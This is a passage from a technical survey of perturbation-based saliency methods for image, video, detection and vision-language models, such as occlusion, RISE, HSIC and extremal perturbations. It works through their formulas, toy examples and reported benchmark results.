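where $a$ and $b$ are 1 when the clocks are visible and 0 when they are hidden, and the $c$'s do the same for four blocks of wallpaper. The score starts at 8. Hiding either clock leaves it at 8, because the other clock is still there, while hiding a block of wallpaper lowers it to 7.5. The search therefore keeps the four wallpaper blocks and spends its remaining 32 passes on them, although the clocks supply 6 of the 8 points.

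The full grid of 14-pixel blocks would also miss the clocks, because it too hides one place at a time. But a coarse first step can lose evidence that the full grid would find. If a 56-pixel block contains one small detail that adds 3 to the score and another that subtracts 3, hiding the whole block leaves the score unchanged, so the search drops the block. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) similarly criticizes rectangular grids because they can put part of an object in the same block as irrelevant or contradictory background, which dilutes the object's signal. *ShapBPT* (2026) avoids a fixed grid by merging pixels step by step into larger regions that follow the picture's content.

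### From photographs to gigapixel slides

Cooper and colleagues' Hierarchical Perturbation (HiPe) replaces the fixed "best four" with a threshold. On a 224-pixel picture it starts with 49 overlapping squares, each 56 pixels wide and filled with its own average colour. The overlap catches features that lie on a border. HiPe adds each drop in the score to the map and ignores rises. It then finds the midpoint between the lowest and highest values on the map, keeps the regions that reach it, and tests them with squares half as wide. It repeats this until the squares are 4 pixels wide or no region is left. A region with a very high value raises the midpoint and eliminates most of the others, so a picture with a single small important feature needs few passes.

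On COCO photographs, HiPe took 0.94 seconds per picture, compared with 25.87 for RISE, 53.4 for extremal perturbation and 0.06 for a gradient map. The brightest point of HiPe's map lay on the named object in 54.6 per cent of cases. RISE and extremal perturbation scored about one point higher and the gradient map scored 35.0, so HiPe kept nearly all of the slower methods' advantage over the gradient map on this test. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that HiPe can't detect two distant features, such as a microwave and an oven, whose combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects.

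The savings matter most for very large images. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, explain classifiers of microscope slides that are up to 110,848 pixels on a side. Their method, Wavelet Find-and-Refine (WaFR), starts from a 4-by-4 grid. It splits a block into quarters if hiding it changes the score by more than a quarter of the largest change at that step. If it splits at most $k$ blocks at each of $\ell$ steps, the search needs at most

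$$17 + 4k\ell$$

passes. With $k=4$ and $\ell=2$ that is 49, which matches the illustration above plus the pass for the unaltered picture. The final map ranks the small blocks that the search picked out first, and 127 random masks supply a ranking for everything else.

The fill value affects how many passes the search takes, as well as the map. WaFR fills hidden blocks from a version of the picture reduced to a 16-by-16 grid of average colours. On photographs of defective industrial products, the search took an average of 98 passes with this fill and 143 with plain grey. Grey removes a block's colour as well as its detail, so more of the large blocks cross the threshold.

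Danese and colleagues tested how the method scales with image size, using artificial scenes that each had one checkerboard target for the network to detect. Each doubling of the image's width, from 256 up to 8,192 pixels, added about five passes, and the brightest point was on the target at least 99.5 per cent of the time. Without the coarse-to-fine search, the overall hit rate fell from 99.7 to 66.5 per cent.

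On the real slides, WaFR took a median of 176 passes, while HiPe needed 88,997. The chance that a tumour patch scored higher than a nearby healthy one was 0.95 for WaFR and 0.62 for sliding occlusion, which was limited to 50 passes and so used large squares. However, Grad-CAM located the tumours better than WaFR, and it needed only one pass. For these slides, the search is therefore worth running mainly when the network's internals are inaccessible.

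The search also helps little on pictures of ordinary size. At 224 pixels, Danese and colleagues got more faithful maps from 1,024 passes with random masks alone than from a search that used about 306 passes, and WaFR skips the search at that size.

Redundancy remained a problem in their tests. When a scene contained two or four copies of the target, WaFR, sliding occlusion and RISE each found between 29 and 70 per cent of them. The grid's position mattered much less. WaFR still found every target centred on the corner where four blocks meet, because hiding a quarter of the checkerboard was enough to change the score.

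### Patches that follow a moving object

In video, the hidden region must also span several frames. A square that stays in one place can cover a diver in the first frame and empty air in the next. In *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*, Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022) therefore made each square follow the motion. For clips of 16 frames, each 112 pixels wide, they placed 196 points on the first frame, 8 pixels apart, and centred a 16-pixel square on each. They then moved the squares using optical flow, an estimate of how each point moves from one frame to the next. For each square, the network classified the clip with that square blanked out along its path.

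A tube may still cover only an arm or a leg. Uchiyama and colleagues therefore compare the paths of the tubes. If $u_i$ lists all the frame-to-frame movements of point $i$, the similarity of two paths is

$$\frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the points move in the same directions throughout, with steps in the same proportions. They hide each tube together with the three most similar ones. The size of the hidden region thus depends partly on what moves together, and it can include separate parts of the same body.

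They scored the maps by how fast the class probability rose as they restored pixels in order of importance, minus the corresponding figure for removing them. On UCF101, a set of human-action clips, the moving tubes scored 0.489 with one network and 0.507 with another, while fixed blocks covering about the same area of each frame scored 0.424 and 0.419. Grouping the tubes explains little of this gap, since single tubes scored 0.482 and 0.488. Following the motion probably explains most of it, though the fixed blocks also lasted for only half the frames.

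Uchiyama and colleagues also tried a shortcut that estimates each drop from the gradient instead of running the network again:

$$D_p \approx \sum_{i\in p} \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i-\mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average fill value estimated from the surrounding pixels. One forward and one backward pass then serve for every tube, and the time per clip falls from 0.73 to 0.30 seconds. But this uses the derivative only at the original clip, so it gives up the main difference between occlusion and a gradient. On UCF101 the score fell from 0.489 to 0.428 with the first network and from 0.507 to 0.460 with the second. On another collection, Kinetics-400, the shortcut did slightly better than the full method with two other networks. It also placed the brightest point on the person more often, which Uchiyama and colleagues tentatively attribute to the gradient's emphasis on edges.

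## RISE: averaging over random masks

A ResNet-50 classifier correctly labelled a photograph of several sheep as "sheep", but also wrongly labelled it as "cow". In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) made a heat map for each label. The "sheep" map was bright on the white sheep, and the "cow" map was bright on the black one. Petsiuk and colleagues suggested that the training pictures contained too few black sheep. In a photograph of two birds, the same network gave "person" a probability of 39 per cent, and the map showed most of the evidence for that label on the left bird.

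Like occlusion with a sliding square, RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) needs only the network's outputs. But it hides about half the picture at a time, in thousands of random patterns, and scores each pixel by the average output over the patterns that leave that pixel visible. If a feature appears twice, some patterns hide one copy and some hide both, wherever the copies are in the picture. A gradient map, by contrast, shows only the effect of tiny changes to the complete picture.

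### The score of a pixel

Let $m$ be a random mask in which each entry is 1 (visible) or 0 (hidden), and let $f$ be the output to explain. Petsiuk and colleagues used the class probability, though any single number will do. The score of pixel $i$ is the expected output given that the pixel is visible:

$$M_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f(m\odot x)\mid m_i=1\big] = \sum_m f(m\odot x)\,P(m\mid m_i=1).$$

A mask that hides pixel $i$ has no chance of occurring once we know the pixel is visible. For every other mask, the conditional probability is $P(m)/P(m_i=1)$. Multiplying by $m_i$ covers both cases, and since $m_i$ is always 0 or 1, $P(m_i=1)$ equals the average value $\mathbb{E}[m_i]$. Therefore

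$$M_i = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[m_i]}\sum_m f(m\odot x)\,m_i\,P(m).$$

There are far too many masks to try them all, so RISE draws $N$ of them at random and takes an average, a Monte Carlo estimate:

$$M_i \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[m_i]}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(m^{(k)}\odot x\big)\,m^{(k)}_i.$$

RISE runs the network on each masked picture, multiplies each mask by the resulting output, and adds up the weighted masks.

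### Making the masks

Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons not to draw a mask by tossing a coin for every pixel. First, slight changes to individual pixels can alter a network's output a great deal, as they do in adversarial images. Second, a 224 × 224 image has $2^{50{,}176}$ possible masks of this kind, and a larger space takes more samples to cover. A further problem is that every such mask would hide about half the pixels of every object, and hardly any would hide a whole object.

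RISE instead tosses a coin for each cell of a small grid. Petsiuk and colleagues used a 7-by-7 grid and kept each cell with probability 1/2, which leaves $2^{49}$ patterns. For a 224-pixel picture, each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide. The program enlarges the grid to 256 by 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values and so avoids sharp edges. It then cuts out a 224-by-224 window at a random offset of up to 32 pixels in each direction, so that the cell borders fall in different places each time. The finished mask has values between 0 and 1, so it dims some pixels without hiding them completely. The weighted sum works just as well with these values.

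The RISE paper uses 4,000 masks for VGG16, an older convolutional network, and 8,000 for ResNet-50, both numbers chosen by experiment. Each mask requires one forward pass.

### Redundant evidence and a high baseline

We can compute RISE scores by hand for $\min(1, x_1+x_2)$ with an irrelevant third input, the function on which single occlusion failed. If we keep each input with probability 1/2, all eight masks are equally likely. When $x_1$ is visible, the output is always 1, so $x_1$ scores 1, as does $x_2$ by the same reasoning. When $x_3$ is visible, the output is 1 in three of the four cases and 0 when both other inputs are hidden, so $x_3$ scores 0.75.

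| Input | Drop when hidden alone | Average output when visible (RISE score) | Average output when hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

RISE ranks the two relevant inputs above the irrelevant one, which neither single occlusion nor the gradient can do here. However, an input with no effect at all still gets three quarters of the top score. The reason is that a RISE score contains the average output over all masks. If $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the average outputs with input $i$ visible and hidden, and $p$ is the probability of keeping an input, then

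$$M_i = \mathbb{E}[f] + (1-p)(A_i - B_i).$$

Only the second term depends on the input, so a RISE score of 0.75 is meaningful only relative to the rest of the map. Most plotting programs rescale the colours so that the lowest score is blank, which hides the baseline but leaves the noise that comes with it.

### Noise, blur and misplaced credit

A network that ignores its input and always outputs $c$ should have a flat RISE map. With a limited number of masks, though, some pixels are by chance visible more often than others, and each pixel's score is proportional to how often it was visible. With on-off masks and $p=1/2$, the scores have a standard deviation of $c/\sqrt{N}$, which is 10 per cent of $c$ for 100 masks and 1.6 per cent for 4,000. Subtracting the average output before weighting the masks would remove this particular noise.

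In the three-input example, the gap between $x_1$ and $x_3$ should be 0.25. Its standard deviation is 0.12 with 100 masks and 0.019 with 4,000, so a small sample will sometimes rank the irrelevant input highest. *GeoXplain* (2026) measured the same effect on weather-forecasting networks. Maps from independent sets of 32 masks had an average correlation of only about 0.06, which rose to 0.68 with sets of 1,024.

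RISE can also, by chance, credit one region for another region's effect on the model's output. If a patch of sky happens to be visible in most of the masks that show the dog, the sky scores high too. Using more masks makes such coincidences rarer. *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) demonstrates an effect called saliency misattribution and traces it to RISE's random sampling.

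More masks don't help when two pixels are visible together because they are close. If the effects of hiding pixels add up, RISE with sharp-edged cells and random shifts blurs the map just as a sliding square of the same width does. Away from the borders, the two maps differ only by an added constant and a factor of $1-p$. With 32-pixel cells, a single important pixel therefore becomes a blot 63 pixels wide, and interpolation spreads it further. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) derives a related result for a network's last, linear layer, where RISE equals gradient times input, apart from a multiplicative and an additive constant. So anything RISE detects that a sliding square of the same size misses must come from the network's nonlinearity.

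A finer grid reduces the blur but needs many more masks. Halving the cell width splits each cell into four, so each new cell has about a quarter of the effect on the output. The noise falls only with the square root of the number of masks, so keeping the same signal-to-noise ratio takes about 16 times as many. Petsiuk and colleagues also found that some maps were noisy, especially when a picture contained objects of different sizes.

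### Fitting a line to the samples

LIME, the method whose maps changed with the fill colour, uses much the same kind of data. It hides superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) and uses the coefficients of the linear formula as their scores. According to *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), LIME typically fits this formula with ridge regression.

An ordinary least-squares fit to the eight masks in the example gives

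$$f \approx 0.25 + 0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 + 0\,x_3.$$

These coefficients are the differences in the last column of the table. The fit puts the baseline into a separate constant, so the irrelevant input gets zero. (LIME itself gives more weight to samples close to the original picture, and ridge regression shrinks the coefficients, so its numbers would differ slightly.)

Petsiuk and colleagues object that superpixels may not match the regions the network uses. If a superpixel covers both a dog's ear and a dark part of the sofa behind it, LIME can't separate them. RISE's shifting cells don't depend on the picture's colours, but this also makes its maps blurry. In Petsiuk and colleagues' comparison, LIME used 1,000 samples, while RISE used at least 4,000.

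### Other masks and other scores

A variant by Sakowicz replaces the square mask cells with the cells of a Voronoi mesh, made by scattering random points and assigning each pixel to its nearest point. These irregular cells can fit an object more closely than squares, and each mask may use a different mesh. On ImageNet pictures, the change modestly improved results in deletion and insertion tests with every setting, and improved them more for pictures with several objects. It improved the position of the map's brightest point only when the cells were large.

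Sakowicz also made sure that no mask hides everything or nothing, since such a mask gives no information about where the evidence is. This makes practically no difference with RISE's usual settings, where the chance of such a mask is $2^{-48}$. But with a 4-by-4 grid and a keep probability of 1/16, more than a third of the masks would be completely black.

For vision transformers, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* describes Transformer Input Sampling, which keeps random subsets of tokens instead of dimming pixels. Like ordinary occlusion done by deleting tokens, it needs no fill value.

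A larger saving came from changing how the outputs become scores. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, draw random on-off masks on the same 7-by-7 grid. Instead of averaging the outputs, they measure how strongly the output depends statistically on whether a patch is visible. Their measure is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, which they estimate as

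$$\frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH).$$

Each entry of $K$ and $L$ corresponds to a pair of masks. An entry of $K$ is 1 if the patch has the same state in both masks and 0 otherwise. An entry of $L$ is close to 1 if the two outputs are similar and falls towards 0 as they become more different. The matrix $H$ subtracts the averages. A patch therefore scores highly if masks in which it has the same state also tend to produce similar outputs.

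In the three-input example, the output is independent of $x_3$, so $x_3$ scores zero apart from sampling error, while $x_1$ and $x_2$ get equal positive scores. HSIC therefore doesn't have a high baseline. But its scores are unsigned, so a patch that counts strongly against the class can score as highly as one that counts for it.

The HSIC method of Novello and colleagues needed 764 or 1,536 masks, which they chose by Latin hypercube sampling to spread them more evenly than random sampling would. On ResNet-50, a map took 0.96 seconds with 764 masks, compared with 8.43 for RISE and 0.36 for a gradient map. When they compared each method's maps with its own map from 13,000 masks, HSIC converged much faster. It scored better than RISE on deletion but worse on insertion, so its advantage in speed is clearer than its advantage in faithfulness.

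HSIC can also score pairs of patches by measuring the dependence on both together and subtracting the dependence on each alone. In a photograph of a puma, the strongest single patch, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2, and the left and right whiskers scored 9.2 as a pair. Novello and colleagues chose this picture for its strong interaction and note that many pictures don't have one.

### Object detectors

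An object detector draws boxes around objects and labels them, so there is no single class score to average. D-RISE, which Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, keeps the masks and changes their weights. For each masked picture, it compares the box to be explained with every box that the detector now proposes. It calculates their similarity by multiplying how much the boxes overlap, how similar their class probabilities are, and how confident the detector is that the new box contains any object. The highest similarity becomes the mask's weight, so the weight falls if masking moves the box or changes its label.

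The maps showed that detectors use evidence outside the box, such as ski poles for skis and a tap for a sink. With 5,000 masks on a 16-by-16 grid, one picture took 70 seconds on the detector YOLOv3 and 170 on Faster R-CNN. A 30-by-30 grid with as many masks produced more speckle. Novello and colleagues later used HSIC to explain a newer detector in 34 seconds per picture, compared with 155 for D-RISE. In one case, where the detector had labelled a zebra as a cat, the HSIC map highlighted a real cat in the corner of the picture. D-RISE did not highlight that cat, even with many masks and several grid sizes.

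### Vision-language models

The same masks can explain a network that produces text. Petsiuk and colleagues used the probability of the next word in a caption as $f$ and obtained separate maps for "horse" and "carriage" in one photograph. Current vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, are much larger, so running thousands of forward passes for one map takes a great deal of computation.

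*AnswerMap* (2026) reduces the computation by dropping random masks. It slices the picture into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each strip alone and asks whether the strip contains the thing in question. The score of a cell is the probability of "yes" for its row times the probability for its column, so an 8-by-8 map takes 16 passes. Blanking out the highest-scoring eighth of the picture changed 53.4 per cent of correct answers to questions about text in photographs, compared with 48.8 per cent for maps made by hiding one cell at a time, which took 65 passes. The baselines did not include RISE. The method also worked on GPT-6 Sol through its public interface. However, multiplying rows by columns cannot represent two separate objects correctly. For example, if they are in opposite corners, the map highlights all four corners.

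Random masking can also fail because the model hardly reacts to it. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) applied RISE to three versions of MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, as they answered questions about chest X-rays. The maps were almost uniform, and their correlation with maps made by hiding one patch at a time was about 0.01. Increasing the number of masks to 1,500 made no difference. The formula predicts this, because every pixel gets the baseline value when every mask gives nearly the same output. Such a map cannot locate the evidence for an answer, but it does not show that the model ignores the X-ray, since hiding single patches did change its outputs.

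As Gu and colleagues point out, methods of this kind usually reduce everything to one score per region. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, add a score for every pair. They study CLIP and similar models, which rate how well a caption fits a picture, and they hide random image patches and random words together. In the three-input example, a fit with pairs is exact:

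$$f = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2.$$

The negative pair term means that the inputs duplicate each other, which no ordinary heat map can show. In a real example, the strongest link was between the word "doll" in the caption and a patch of the picture that contained the word "dollar".

Because CLIP processes pictures and captions separately, 1,000 masked pictures and 1,000 masked captions give a million combinations from 2,000 encodings. Baniecki and colleagues used about two million combinations per explanation. They also varied the probability of keeping each part. A probability of 70 per cent gave more faithful results when less than half of the input was missing, and 30 per cent when more than half was missing. Choosing a probability of 1/2, as RISE does, therefore means choosing which masked pictures the map should describe.

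In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied random masks to π0.5, a robot model that turns camera pictures and an instruction into movements. They blurred random regions and attributed the resulting change in the predicted movement to the hidden regions. With 100 masks, a map took 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.079 seconds for a single prediction, so the method is too slow to use while the robot is moving. The robot succeeded less often when more of the highest-scoring area lay on irrelevant background, with a correlation of −0.77 at the best of the five cut-offs they tried.

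## Extremal perturbations: searching for the smallest sufficient region

RISE averages over thousands of random masks. A program can instead search for a single mask that changes the output a lot while hiding little of the picture. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, did this for a photograph from the class "chocolate sauce". The mask covered the spoon, not the jar of sauce. When they edited the photograph by hand, removing the spoon lowered the probability of that class more than removing the jar. They suspect that ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars.

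### An objective with three terms

Fong and Vedaldi describe two "games". The deletion game looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the class probability collapse. The preservation game looks for the smallest region that keeps the probability high on its own. For deletion, the program minimises

$$\lambda_1\sum_i (1-m_i)\;+\;\lambda_2\sum_i \lVert\nabla m_i\rVert_\beta^\beta\;+\;P_c(m\otimes x),$$

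where $m\otimes x$ is the picture with the mask applied. The first term grows with the hidden area. The second grows wherever neighbouring mask values differ, which discourages ragged shapes. The third is the class probability that survives. The search starts from a round mask in the middle of the picture and improves it over 300 steps.

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the relative importance of these terms, and neither has a natural value. Suppose the third term were a class score, and one network's scores were all twice as large as another's. Both networks would always choose the same class, but the same $\lambda_1$ would penalise area only half as strongly, relative to the score, in the first. The two searches could then return masks of different sizes although the evidence was the same. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick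 and Vedaldi (2019) criticise the earlier method because different weights produce different masks and there is no clear way to compare them.

### Masks that fool the network

When a search can set every pixel of the mask freely, drawing a pattern that confuses the network is easier than removing the object. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask added fine swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it drew sharp edges in the sky and left in place the pole it was supposed to delete. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, show a mask that barely changes a photograph of a tabby cat to the human eye but makes the network stop recognising it. The objective alone can't rule out these masks, because they all lower the probability while hiding little.

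Fong and Vedaldi make such patterns hard for the optimisation to produce. They optimise a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values, which they then enlarge, and they penalise roughness in it. They also shift the picture randomly by a few pixels at each step so that the mask can't depend on exact positions. They prefer to blur the masked region to avoid sharp edges.

To check the result, they simplified the masks for 5,000 pictures to black-and-white shapes and filled the masked areas with a constant colour, noise or blur. The class probability fell quickly with all three, although the search had used only blur. This is good evidence that the masks covered something the network needed, since a pattern tuned to blur would probably not have worked with a simplified mask and a different fill. However, the same restrictions made the method poor at very small objects.

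*Extremal perturbations* keep the masks smooth for the same reason, which limits the detail the masks can show. In *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022), pixel masks without a smoothness constraint created far more artificial edges than Fong and colleagues' smooth masks. But the smooth masks could not delete fine, irrelevant detail inside the region they kept.

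### Fixing the area

An extremal perturbation is the mask with the greatest effect among all smooth masks of a given area. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of sufficiently smooth masks and $a$ is a fraction of the picture, the program looks for

$$m_a = \arg\max_{m\in\mathcal{M},\ \mathrm{area}(m)=a} S_c(m\otimes x).$$

It repeats the search for several areas and picks the smallest one that reaches a chosen score $S_0$:

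$$a^* = \min\{a : S_c(m_a\otimes x)\ge S_0\}.$$

Doubling all the scores, including $S_0$, no longer changes the result. Fong and colleagues set $S_0$ to the score of the whole picture and tried regions covering 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of it. A small region can match or exceed the whole picture's score because the mask also hides evidence against the class. In a photograph of a porcupine, a region covering about 15 per cent of the picture scored higher than the whole picture.

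By definition, no smaller mask reaches the threshold, so one extremal mask describes the network's response to a whole family of masks. In practice, the smallest sufficient region may be smaller than the one the method reports, because a gradient search can miss the best mask and $a^*$ can only be one of the areas tried.

Holding the area fixed takes some care, because the search works with mask values anywhere between 0 and 1. Fong and colleagues sort the values from lowest to highest and compare the sorted list with the list that a perfect mask would give, which is all zeros followed by the right number of ones:

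$$R_a(m) = \lVert \mathrm{sort}(m) - r_a\rVert^2.$$

For a mask of four pixels with a target area of one half, $r_a = (0,0,1,1)$. Sorting the mask $(0.9,\,0.2,\,0.1,\,0.8)$ gives $(0.1,\,0.2,\,0.8,\,0.9)$, so its penalty is $0.01+0.04+0.04+0.01=0.10$. A mask with all four values at 0.5 has the same average, but its penalty is 1. The penalty therefore controls the area and pushes each value towards 0 or 1, without specifying which pixels to keep.

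The program maximises $S_c(m\otimes x)-\lambda R_a(m)$, which again includes a weight, $\lambda$, but for a different purpose. Fong and colleagues start $\lambda$ at 300 and double it twice during the search to give the mask almost exactly the required area. By then, the exact value of $\lambda$ makes little difference to the mask.

### Smooth edges and graded blur

The usual way to smooth a mask is to average each value with its neighbours, but an isolated 1 would then shrink to a small fraction, and the mask would no longer be close to binary. Fong and colleagues take a maximum instead of an average. From a coarse mask $\bar m$ and a bump-shaped kernel $k$ with height 1 at its centre, they compute

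$$m(u) = \max_v\, k(u-v)\,\bar m(v).$$

Every 1 in the coarse mask stays a 1 and gains a soft edge, and the finished mask can't change faster from pixel to pixel than the kernel does. A strict maximum passes a gradient to only one coarse value at a time, which slows the search. They therefore replace it with a weighted average that strongly favours the largest values:

$$\mathrm{smax}_T(f) = \frac{\sum_u f(u)\,e^{f(u)/T}}{\sum_u e^{f(u)/T}}.$$

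As $T$ falls towards 0 this approaches the maximum, and as $T$ grows it approaches the plain average. They used $1/T\approx 20$.

The mask sets how strongly the program blurs each pixel. A pixel with mask value 1 stays sharp, one with value 0 gets the full blur, and one with value 0.5 gets a blur half as wide. To save time, the program prepares increasingly blurred copies of the picture and interpolates between them.

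*Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) restricts the shape much further. It describes the region by a centre and a distance to the edge in each direction, so a few coefficients define one smooth, closed outline. For a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet pictures, 78 per cent of the map lay inside the marked object, compared with 81 per cent for extremal perturbations. For a self-supervised vision transformer, the figures were 81 per cent for the outline and 76 per cent for extremal perturbations. The outline suits rounded objects better than long thin ones. The method's objective compares the network's internal features for the masked and complete pictures, not a class score, so it can't produce separate maps for "cat" and "dog".

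### Preserving evidence and deleting it

Preservation and deletion can select very different regions when evidence is redundant. Take $f=\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$ again, with all inputs equal to 1 and an irrelevant $x_3$. Keeping either $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone gives an output of 1, so the smallest sufficient region is a single input, and the search returns whichever of the two it happens to reach. To bring the output down to 0, the mask has to delete both $x_1$ and $x_2$.

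Deletion therefore marks both copies of duplicated evidence, to which a gradient and single occlusion both assign zero. Preservation marks only one copy, so the region outside its mask may still contain strong evidence for the class. Dabkowski and Gal show this with a photograph of several seals. The smallest sufficient region contained only one seal, with parts of its face and whiskers, and the network was still more than 90 per cent confident, while the smallest destroying region was much larger.

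Fong and colleagues mostly use preservation. They also describe a hybrid, which Dabkowski and Gal had used earlier, that maximises

$$S_c(m\otimes x) - S_c\big((1-m)\otimes x\big),$$

the score of the region minus the score of everything else. In the three-input example this favours keeping both $x_1$ and $x_2$.

### Why a perturbation method needs gradients

The objective concerns large changes to the picture, but the search for the mask uses gradients because they take less computation. Testing a small change to each of the 784 values in a 28 by 28 mask would take 784 forward passes per step, while one backward pass gives the effect of all of them.

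These gradients contain information that an ordinary gradient map lacks, because the program calculates them on partly hidden pictures. In the three-input example, the derivatives at the complete picture are all zero. Once the mask dims $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.4 each, the output is 0.8, and the derivative is 1 for both of them and still 0 for $x_3$. Fong and Vedaldi call their method "iterated gradients" for this reason. With a black fill, the derivative with respect to the mask equals gradient times input while the mask hides nothing, but the two can differ once it hides part of the picture.

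Anyone can check the final mask by applying it to the image and running the network on the result. Fong and Vedaldi did this to compare their mask for a truck with a map from contrastive excitation backpropagation, which highlighted the back bumper. Blurring a box around the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box placed according to their own mask lowered it substantially. The search needs derivatives, so it won't work on a service that returns only scores, even though their title refers to "black boxes".

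The method is also slow. Fong and colleagues used 1,600 steps per mask, each with a forward and a backward pass. Six areas therefore take 9,600 forward and 9,600 backward passes, compared with RISE's 8,000 forward passes for a ResNet-50.

### A region is not a ranking

Fong and colleagues tested whether larger extremal masks give higher scores. For 98.45 per cent of ImageNet's validation pictures, the score never fell as the area grew towards $a^*$. They take this as a sign that the network usually accumulates evidence steadily. However, many pictures may have passed the test automatically. If they used the same six areas, this happened whenever the smallest sufficient area was 5 or 10 per cent, because there was at most one smaller mask to compare.

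A steadily rising score doesn't mean that each mask contains the smaller ones. Let

$$f = 0.6\,x_1 + x_2x_3,$$

with each input either kept at 1 or hidden. The best single input to keep is $x_1$, which gives 0.6. The best pair is $x_2$ and $x_3$, which gives 1. The score rises with area, but the two masks have nothing in common.

A near-binary mask divides the picture into what to keep and what to hide. The pixels it keeps all have nearly the same value, so unlike a usual heat map, it has no most important point. The pointing game needs such a point, so Fong and colleagues added up masks of four sizes and blurred the sum. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, instead force each mask to lie inside the next larger one and average the masks into a single ranking. If the best masks of each size don't nest, any single ranking must lose some of their quality.

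Keeping a fixed amount also works inside the network. Fong and colleagues applied this idea to a 528-channel layer of GoogLeNet, giving each channel one mask value. In one example, 25 channels were enough to keep the full class score. This shows which features the network needed, which no map of the picture can do, but someone still has to work out what each channel responds to.

### Choosing regions without gradients

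In July 2026, Gu and colleagues returned to the search for a small sufficient region, using only forward passes. They divide a picture into 64 regions and look for the best set of exactly eight. Their method, TRACE, draws 32 random sets, runs the network on each with everything else hidden, and notes which regions appear in the seven best. It then makes those regions more likely to be drawn in the next round. After five rounds, or at most 160 masks, it returns the best set it has seen.

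TRACE can score whole combinations, so it can find $x_2$ and $x_3$ in the example above. A greedy search adds whichever region raises the output most at each step, so it would start with $x_1$. When they need to rank every region, Gu and colleagues use TRACE to select the first regions and a greedy search to order the rest. On CLIP ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer, this raised the insertion score from 0.8431 to 0.8679 and took fewer forward passes than the greedy search alone. The insertion score measures how fast the class probability recovers as regions are restored.

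On a ResNet-101, the improvement was smaller, from 0.8407 to 0.8478, and the deletion score got slightly worse, from 0.130 to 0.142, so a set that is good to keep is not necessarily good to remove.

Gu and colleagues also tried starting the greedy search from a continuous mask, which they found by gradient steps and rounded to whole regions. On 100 pictures, this gave insertion scores of 0.812 to 0.821, below the 0.825 to 0.827 for randomly chosen regions and well below TRACE's 0.872. The result is evidence against rounding a continuous mask, but not directly against extremal perturbations, because the search took only 25 steps and had a different objective.

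Their masks also did not nest. The top four regions of an eight-region mask matched only 43 per cent of a separately chosen four-region mask, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance. Some of the mismatch may come from the randomness of the search.

Showing a vision-language model only the selected regions of a picture can correct its wrong answers. Gu and colleagues took questions that a model had answered wrongly about whether an object was present, and showed the model only ten regions chosen by TRACE. This corrected 94.4 per cent of 270 answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 96 per cent of 300 from LLaVA-v1.5-7B. A full greedy ranking corrected about 99 per cent for both, but it needed more than 4,000 passes per question instead of about 165. The search selects regions that favour the right answer, so someone has to know that answer first. The experiment therefore shows that the picture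 contained enough evidence for the model to answer correctly, but the method can't yet be used to catch errors.

### Networks that predict the mask

All these searches must be run again for every picture. Dabkowski and Gal avoided this by training a second network to produce the mask directly. The training objective rewards small, smooth regions that give a high class probability when shown alone and leave a low one when removed. After training on 250,000 pictures, the network processed more than 100 a second.

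At first the mask network marked the main object whichever class was requested. Dabkowski and Gal solved this by requesting, 30 per cent of the time, a class that wasn't in the picture and penalising any region the network marked. They also varied the fill at random, using blur half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise, so that the network couldn't learn to exploit either one. They expected a trained network to produce fewer adversarial masks than a separate search for each picture, because it has to find patterns that work across many pictures. However, a trained network may mark what usually matters for a class and miss what was unusual about one decision.

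Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a mask network to rank pixels instead of selecting a region. Their method, Ra-NEM, reads the classifier's internal features and gives every pixel a score. During training, it adds random noise to the scores, keeps the top $k$ pixels for a randomly chosen $k$, and fills in the rest. The reward is the probability that the classifier then gives to the class it chose for the complete picture. Because $k$ varies over the whole range, the average reward approximates the area under the insertion or deletion curve, depending on the fill. Selecting the top $k$ has no useful derivative, so the backward pass uses a smooth threshold instead.

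Møller and colleagues compared nine methods on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The scores below are the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better.

| Network | Ra-NEM | RISE | Extremal perturbation | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.607 | 0.568 | 0.436 | 0.396 |
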